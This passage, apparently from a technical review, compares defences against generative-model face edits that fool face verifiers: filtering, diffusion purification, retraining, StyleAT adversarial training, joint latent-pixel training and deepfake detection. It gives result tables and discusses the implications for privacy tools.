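A defence can change the image before it reaches the verifier, change the verifier itself, or add a separate system that looks for signs of manipulation. Kilany and Mahfouz similarly divide defences against adversarial images into those that alter the model's training and those that leave the model alone and process the image. According to Shapira and colleagues, no established defence dealt with general latent edits of faces before their own, StyleAT.

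### Filtering the image

HRFA's edits survived a mean filter much better than PGD's noise did. Le and Carlsson tested StyleAdv against six simple defences: JPEG compression, Gaussian blur, random noise, spatial smoothing, feature squeezing (which allows each pixel fewer possible values) and total variation minimisation (which evens out small differences between neighbouring pixels). They measured the embedding distance between the original photograph and the edited one after applying each defence.

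No filter lowered the distance much. For the latent version of StyleAdv, the average distance was about 0.30 after JPEG compression and 0.32 after random noise, close to the unfiltered result. For the residual version, it was 0.42 without a filter, 0.41 after compression and 0.43 after noise. This is more surprising for the residual version because it works by changing fine detail. The residual enters the generator at a resolution of 64 × 64, so its changes may be too coarse for these filters to remove.

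However, average distances are a poor substitute for success rates. The averages for the latent version are below the thresholds of about 0.41 and 0.42 that Le and Carlsson give for their two ArcFace verifiers. If they used one of these verifiers, it probably accepted many of the edited images even without a filter. Part of each distance also comes from inversion error, which a filter cannot undo.

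Shapira and colleagues made the attack images against an ordinary verifier, then applied the same six filters and counted the accepted pairs. The best filter raised ResNet's robust accuracy by 6.0 percentage points against BoundStyle, and filters raised it by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate. Removing fine detail restored many of the matches, which fits the frequency analysis and is more direct evidence.

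### Purifying the image with a diffusion model

DiffPure, a defence developed for image classifiers, adds random noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. The noise masks small adversarial changes, and the model redraws the fine detail based on what it has learned about ordinary images.

Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPure raised robust accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points and beat every filter at moderate and large edit lengths. However, it lowered robust accuracy against BoundStyle by up to 6.0 points. They suggest that purification works when the adversarial change resembles the noise patterns that diffusion models handle, and fails against edits to StyleGAN's codes.

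A simpler explanation is also possible. An older or wider face is still a plausible face, so the diffusion model would have no tendency to restore the original one. Redrawing the detail may also remove some of what identifies the person. Redrawing helps enough against DiffPrivate to outweigh this loss, but it helps little against BoundStyle.

Purification would therefore help or hurt a system that cannot tell which attack it faces, depending on the attacker's choice of generator. The attackers in these tests also did not plan for the filter or purifier, so even the gains against DiffPrivate may be smaller against attackers who do.

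### Retraining on edited photographs

The alternative is to train the recognition model on edited faces. Le and Carlsson tried this as a stress test of their privacy tool. In each run, they picked one of 530 people from FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, and edited 70% of that person's training photographs. They trained an ArcFace model on these and the other people's photographs, then measured how often it failed to recognise the chosen person in unaltered test photographs. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

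| Tool used on the training photographs | Error rate, original model | Error rate, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Fawkes | 61.7% | 6.4% |
| SemanticAdv | 95.1% | 27.6% |
| StyleAdv, residual version | 98.8% | 23.0% |
| StyleAdv, latent version | 99.7% | 35.9% |

Retraining removed all of the protection Fawkes provided by changing pixels, and most of the protection the other tools provided. StyleAdv's latent edits remained the most effective, although 20 people are too few to rank the last three tools with confidence.

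This test favoured the defender because the model trained on edited photographs of the same person it later had to recognise. It may have learned that person's face without getting better at handling edits to other faces. A verifier at a border or on a phone has to compare people who were not in its training data.

### How StyleAT trains a verifier

StyleAT is a form of adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks made against its current weights. Shapira and colleagues started from ordinary pretrained verifiers and trained them further on pairs of photographs of the same person. For every pair, the method uses three versions of one photograph:

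1. The clean branch uses the unaltered photograph, to preserve ordinary accuracy.
2. The latent branch edits the face with the three-step version of BoundStyle, at a budget of 3.
3. The pixel branch takes the edited face from the latent branch and adds a PGD perturbation of up to 24 steps out of 255 per pixel value, in two rounds.

Each branch has a triplet loss, similar to the one that trained FaceNet. The anchor $a$ is the photograph in its clean, edited or perturbed version. The positive $p$ is the other photograph of the same person, and the negative $n$ is whichever photograph of somebody else in the batch looks most similar to the anchor under the current weights. With $s$ for the similarity between two embeddings and $\mu$ for a small margin, the loss is

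$$\max\big(0,\; s(n, a) - s(p, a) + \mu\big).$$

If the margin is 0.2, and an edited face has similarity 0.5 to the person's other photograph and 0.45 to a stranger's, the loss is 0.15. Training then raises the first similarity and lowers the second, and the loss reaches zero when the first exceeds the second by 0.2. The loss uses the most similar stranger because a verifier could otherwise learn to tolerate edits by accepting almost everyone.

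The total loss is a weighted sum of the losses from the three branches. For ResNet, the weights were 0.35 for the clean branch, 0.45 for the latent branch and 0.20 for the pixel branch. For RepVGG, they were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Shapira and colleagues had to search for these values separately for each verifier, so a third would probably need its own search.

The three-step attack saves time and was still fairly strong in the tests on the ordinary ResNet. Earlier research on pixel attacks had also shown that training on fast, weak attacks can protect a model against much stronger ones.

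### Results when the attacker has full access

In the hardest test, the attacker has the weights of the StyleAT-trained verifier and runs the full 30-step BoundStyle attack against it. The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet.

| Edit budget β | LFW, ordinary | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, ordinary | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 93.5% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
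| 1.5 | 83.8% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |

StyleAT helped at every budget and did not reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. The gain depended heavily on the dataset. At a budget of 3, accuracy rose by 11.2 points on LFW but by only 0.7 on VGG-Face, which is one pair out of 156. RepVGG's accuracy showed the same pattern, rising from 40.5% to 54.3% on LFW and from 32.0% to 35.7% on VGG-Face.

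Shapira and colleagues report that on LFW, the 95% ranges for StyleAT and the ordinary verifiers do not overlap at budgets from 1.5 to 3. That seems slightly too strong for ResNet at a budget of 3. The ordinary ResNet's range ends at 46.2%, and with this many pairs, the range for StyleAT's accuracy of 50.7% should start at about 44%. The gain of 11.2 points is still unlikely to be due to chance. On VGG-Face, the ranges overlap at every budget, so the evidence there is mainly that StyleAT makes a small gain each time.

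Robust accuracy also counts every acceptance as correct. At a budget of 3, people accepted only a third of the edited pairs, so a verifier that accepts half of them is not clearly making better decisions. The gains at smaller budgets are more useful, because more people still recognised the faces. Shapira and colleagues held false acceptances of unaltered strangers at 1%, but they did not test impersonation. A verifier that has learned to ignore changes in nose shape or face width might accept impersonators more easily.

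### Results when the attacker does not know the defence

Shapira and colleagues also tested StyleAT on images made against the ordinary verifiers, the same setting as in the filter tests. The gains were much larger: up to 33.3 points against BoundStyle and up to 50.9 against DiffPrivate. (The paper's introduction gives lower maximums of 28.6 and 46.3 points.)

The largest gain came from RepVGG on LFW, with DiffPrivate's edit length capped at 6.

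| Verifier and attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RepVGG, attacked directly | 38.0% |
| StyleAT RepVGG, attacked directly | 50.0% |
| StyleAT RepVGG, shown images made against the ordinary RepVGG | 88.9% |

The last row is a weaker test because the search never used the hardened verifier's gradients. This makes it a transfer experiment, and DiffPrivate's images transfer poorly even between ordinary verifiers, with an average transfer score of 0.43 on LFW. The ordinary RepVGG rejected 62% of the pairs, so at that score, another ordinary verifier with no defence would reject about 27% and accept about 73%.

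This estimate probably exaggerates how much of the gain comes from a change of weights alone. The hardened RepVGG started from the ordinary one, so adversarial images should transfer to it more easily than to an unrelated network. A good control would be to train the ordinary verifier for equally long on unaltered photographs only, then test it on the same images.

### What the pixel branch and patch training contribute

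StyleAT's training did not include DiffPrivate, and Shapira and colleagues present the gains against it as evidence that the defence generalises to unfamiliar attacks. Their test without the pixel branch complicates that claim. The table gives ResNet's robust accuracy on LFW when the attacker has full access.

| Attack | Ordinary | StyleAT without pixel branch | Full StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, budget 2 | 70.8% | 83.8% | 84.3% |
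| BoundStyle, budget 3 | 39.5% | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| DiffPrivate, length 4 | 71.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| DiffPrivate, length 5 | 41.7% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| DiffPrivate, length 6 | 33.8% | 38.0% | 47.2% |

The pixel branch made almost no difference against BoundStyle, but it supplied about 9 of the 13 points gained against DiffPrivate at length 6. Training on latent edits alone therefore gained only 4 to 8 points against another generator at these lengths. Much of the remaining gain probably came from resistance to the noise in DiffPrivate's images.

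The reverse test would be to train without latent edits. Shapira and colleagues did not run it, but they point to DOA, an older defence, as a close substitute. DOA trains a verifier on faces partly covered by adversarial patches, to protect it from attacks such as patterned eyeglasses. Against DiffPrivate, it did about as well as StyleAT, raising ResNet's accuracy on LFW from 41.7% to 54.6% at length 5. Against BoundStyle, it usually lowered accuracy. At a budget of 3, ResNet's accuracy fell from 39.5% to 35.4% on LFW, and RepVGG's fell from 40.5% to 34.5%.

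DOA is an imperfect substitute for training with the pixel branch alone, because a patch covers a small area with an extreme pattern, while PGD changes the whole image slightly. The results still show that robustness to one kind of manipulation can come with greater weakness to another.

### Joint latent and pixel training in image classification

Research on image classifiers had already reached a similar conclusion in a setting without inversion error. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues trained a StyleGAN on photographs from ten broad categories of ImageNet, then replaced each photograph with its reconstruction so that every image in the new dataset had an exactly known latent code.

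The experiments compared classifiers trained on pixel attacks, latent attacks and both. In joint training, the classifier is trained on two separate adversarial versions of each image to minimise the sum of the two losses. StyleAT instead adds its pixel perturbation to the latently edited image.

| Training | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on latent codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
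| Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Training on only pixel attacks or only latent attacks gave little or no protection against the other kind. Training on both kept nearly all of the protection against pixel attacks and about three quarters of the protection against latent ones. It also helped against attacks not used in training. Under an artificial fog attack, accuracy was 31.8% after joint training, compared with 19.8% after pixel training alone.

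Latent training also made the classifier more accurate on unaltered images. This supports Stutz and colleagues' argument that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors, so learning from them should reduce other ordinary errors. StyleAT could hardly show this benefit, because its verifiers already accepted at least 99% of unaltered pairs.

Real photographs lack exact codes, which can cause problems. In *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021) combined a latent edit and a pixel perturbation in a single training image. On CIFAR-10, they compared codes from a GAN with codes from a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a generator built from reversible steps, so it can reproduce any image exactly.

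| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | PGD on pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attacks only | 84.2% | 49.9% |
| Joint, GAN codes | 76.4% | 47.0% |
| Joint, flow codes | 82.8% | 53.2% |

Joint training did worse than pixel training on both measures when it used the GAN's inexact reconstructions. With the flow, it lost a little ordinary accuracy but gained robustness. However, the flow's code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, so it does not confine edits to realistic pictures the way StyleGAN largely does. StyleAT instead reduces the problem of inexact reconstructions by improving them with pivotal tuning and by keeping the original photographs in its clean branch.

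### Cost and guarantees

Shapira and colleagues trained each verifier for about four days on eight GPUs, and repeated this several times to find good settings. That time excludes the one-time inversion of the training photographs. After training, a StyleAT verifier is as fast as an ordinary one, whereas a filter or purifier adds computation to each comparison.

The defence offers no guarantees. A better search might find edits that BoundStyle missed, and the hardened verifiers still failed often at large budgets. Shapira and colleagues suggest adapting randomized smoothing, which bases a model's answer on many randomly altered copies of the input. For some models, this allows a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. In a latent space, the proof would cover only faces that the generator can make.

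### Detecting synthetic images

Since a generator produces the altered face, a system could also look for signs of synthesis. StyleGAN edits may be relatively easy to detect. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three face-editing tools and found detection accuracy of 94.5% for the one based on StyleGAN, 92.6% for one based on diffusion and 91.4% for the third. However, detectors in the same study did much worse on videos from social media, and one fell from 99% on a standard benchmark to 69%.

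As Shapira and colleagues point out, even a perfect detector would not show whether an edited face belongs to the enrolled person. A detector is still a useful addition to a robust verifier because the system can use it to decide when to ask for a new photograph or a human review. Rejecting every flagged image would be reasonable only where legitimate users rarely submit edited photographs.

People often submit filtered photos on social media and in many online identity checks. In *Deceptive Beauty*, Concas, La Cava and colleagues (2025) applied a skin-smoothing filter to genuine and fake faces and tested two deepfake detectors. With the strongest smoothing, AlexNet's false alarms on genuine faces rose from 22.4% to 57.0%. VGG19's false alarms fell from 30.2% to 25.0%, but the share of fakes it missed rose from 30.1% to 48.4%.

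False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 photographs, of which 10 are attacks. At AlexNet's false-alarm rates, the detector would flag about 2,240 genuine photographs if nobody used the filter and about 5,700 if everybody did. In either case, false alarms would far outnumber the 10 attacks.

Concas and colleagues found an even larger effect on detectors of morphs, which are blends of two people's faces that can match both. Light smoothing raised the false alarm rate to 70% for AlexNet and 90% for VGG19. All the rates for smoothed faces are multiples of ten, which suggests that the test included very few genuine faces, so the exact figures are unreliable. Flagging a smoothed photograph is in one sense correct, as Concas and colleagues also note, because someone has manipulated it, but the detector wrongly classifies a cosmetic change as an attack.

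Other kinds of retouching have less consistent effects. In the tests by Yang, Wang and colleagues, heavy face brightening raised one detector's false-alarm rate from 21.7% to 35.0%. In their text, they also attribute an increase in false alarms to heavy skin smoothing, but their table shows a rate of 33.3% after slight smoothing and 20.5% after heavy smoothing.

Ordinary editing can also hide fakes. *Realism to Deception* (2025) reports that common face-enhancement tools obscure the fine traces that deepfake detectors rely on. Carlini and Farid (2020) showed in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* that an early generation of detectors was also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a large set of adversarial images and found that it made every additional detector they tested less accurate.

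Kilany and Mahfouz describe a system that purifies only the images a detector flags, which avoids damaging genuine photographs and causing false rejections. This could work against DiffPrivate, but purification would probably make matters worse against BoundStyle, even if the detector flagged the right images.

### Consequences for privacy tools

Any defence that helps a verifier recognise edited faces also weakens tools that edit portraits to protect people from recognition. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers trained with StyleAT still recognise faces protected by such edits. They tested DiffPrivate, itself a privacy tool, but did not test StyleAdv.

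The results most relevant to privacy are those where the attacker does not know the defence. Someone who posts an edited portrait rarely knows which verifier will process it and cannot change copies that others have saved, while the verifier's owner can retrain it years later. In the RepVGG example, the ordinary verifier matched 38.0% of the faces protected by DiffPrivate, and the hardened one matched 88.9% of the same images.

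Le and Carlsson argue that retraining takes too much computation to be practical in many real situations. StyleAT takes 32 processor-days per verifier, plus preparation and trial runs, which is a barrier for a small organisation but not for a large company or a government. In their own test, StyleAdv's latent edits still caused errors on 35.9% of photographs after retraining, so some protection can remain. The amount left for a particular person depends on the verifier, and the person has no way to check it.
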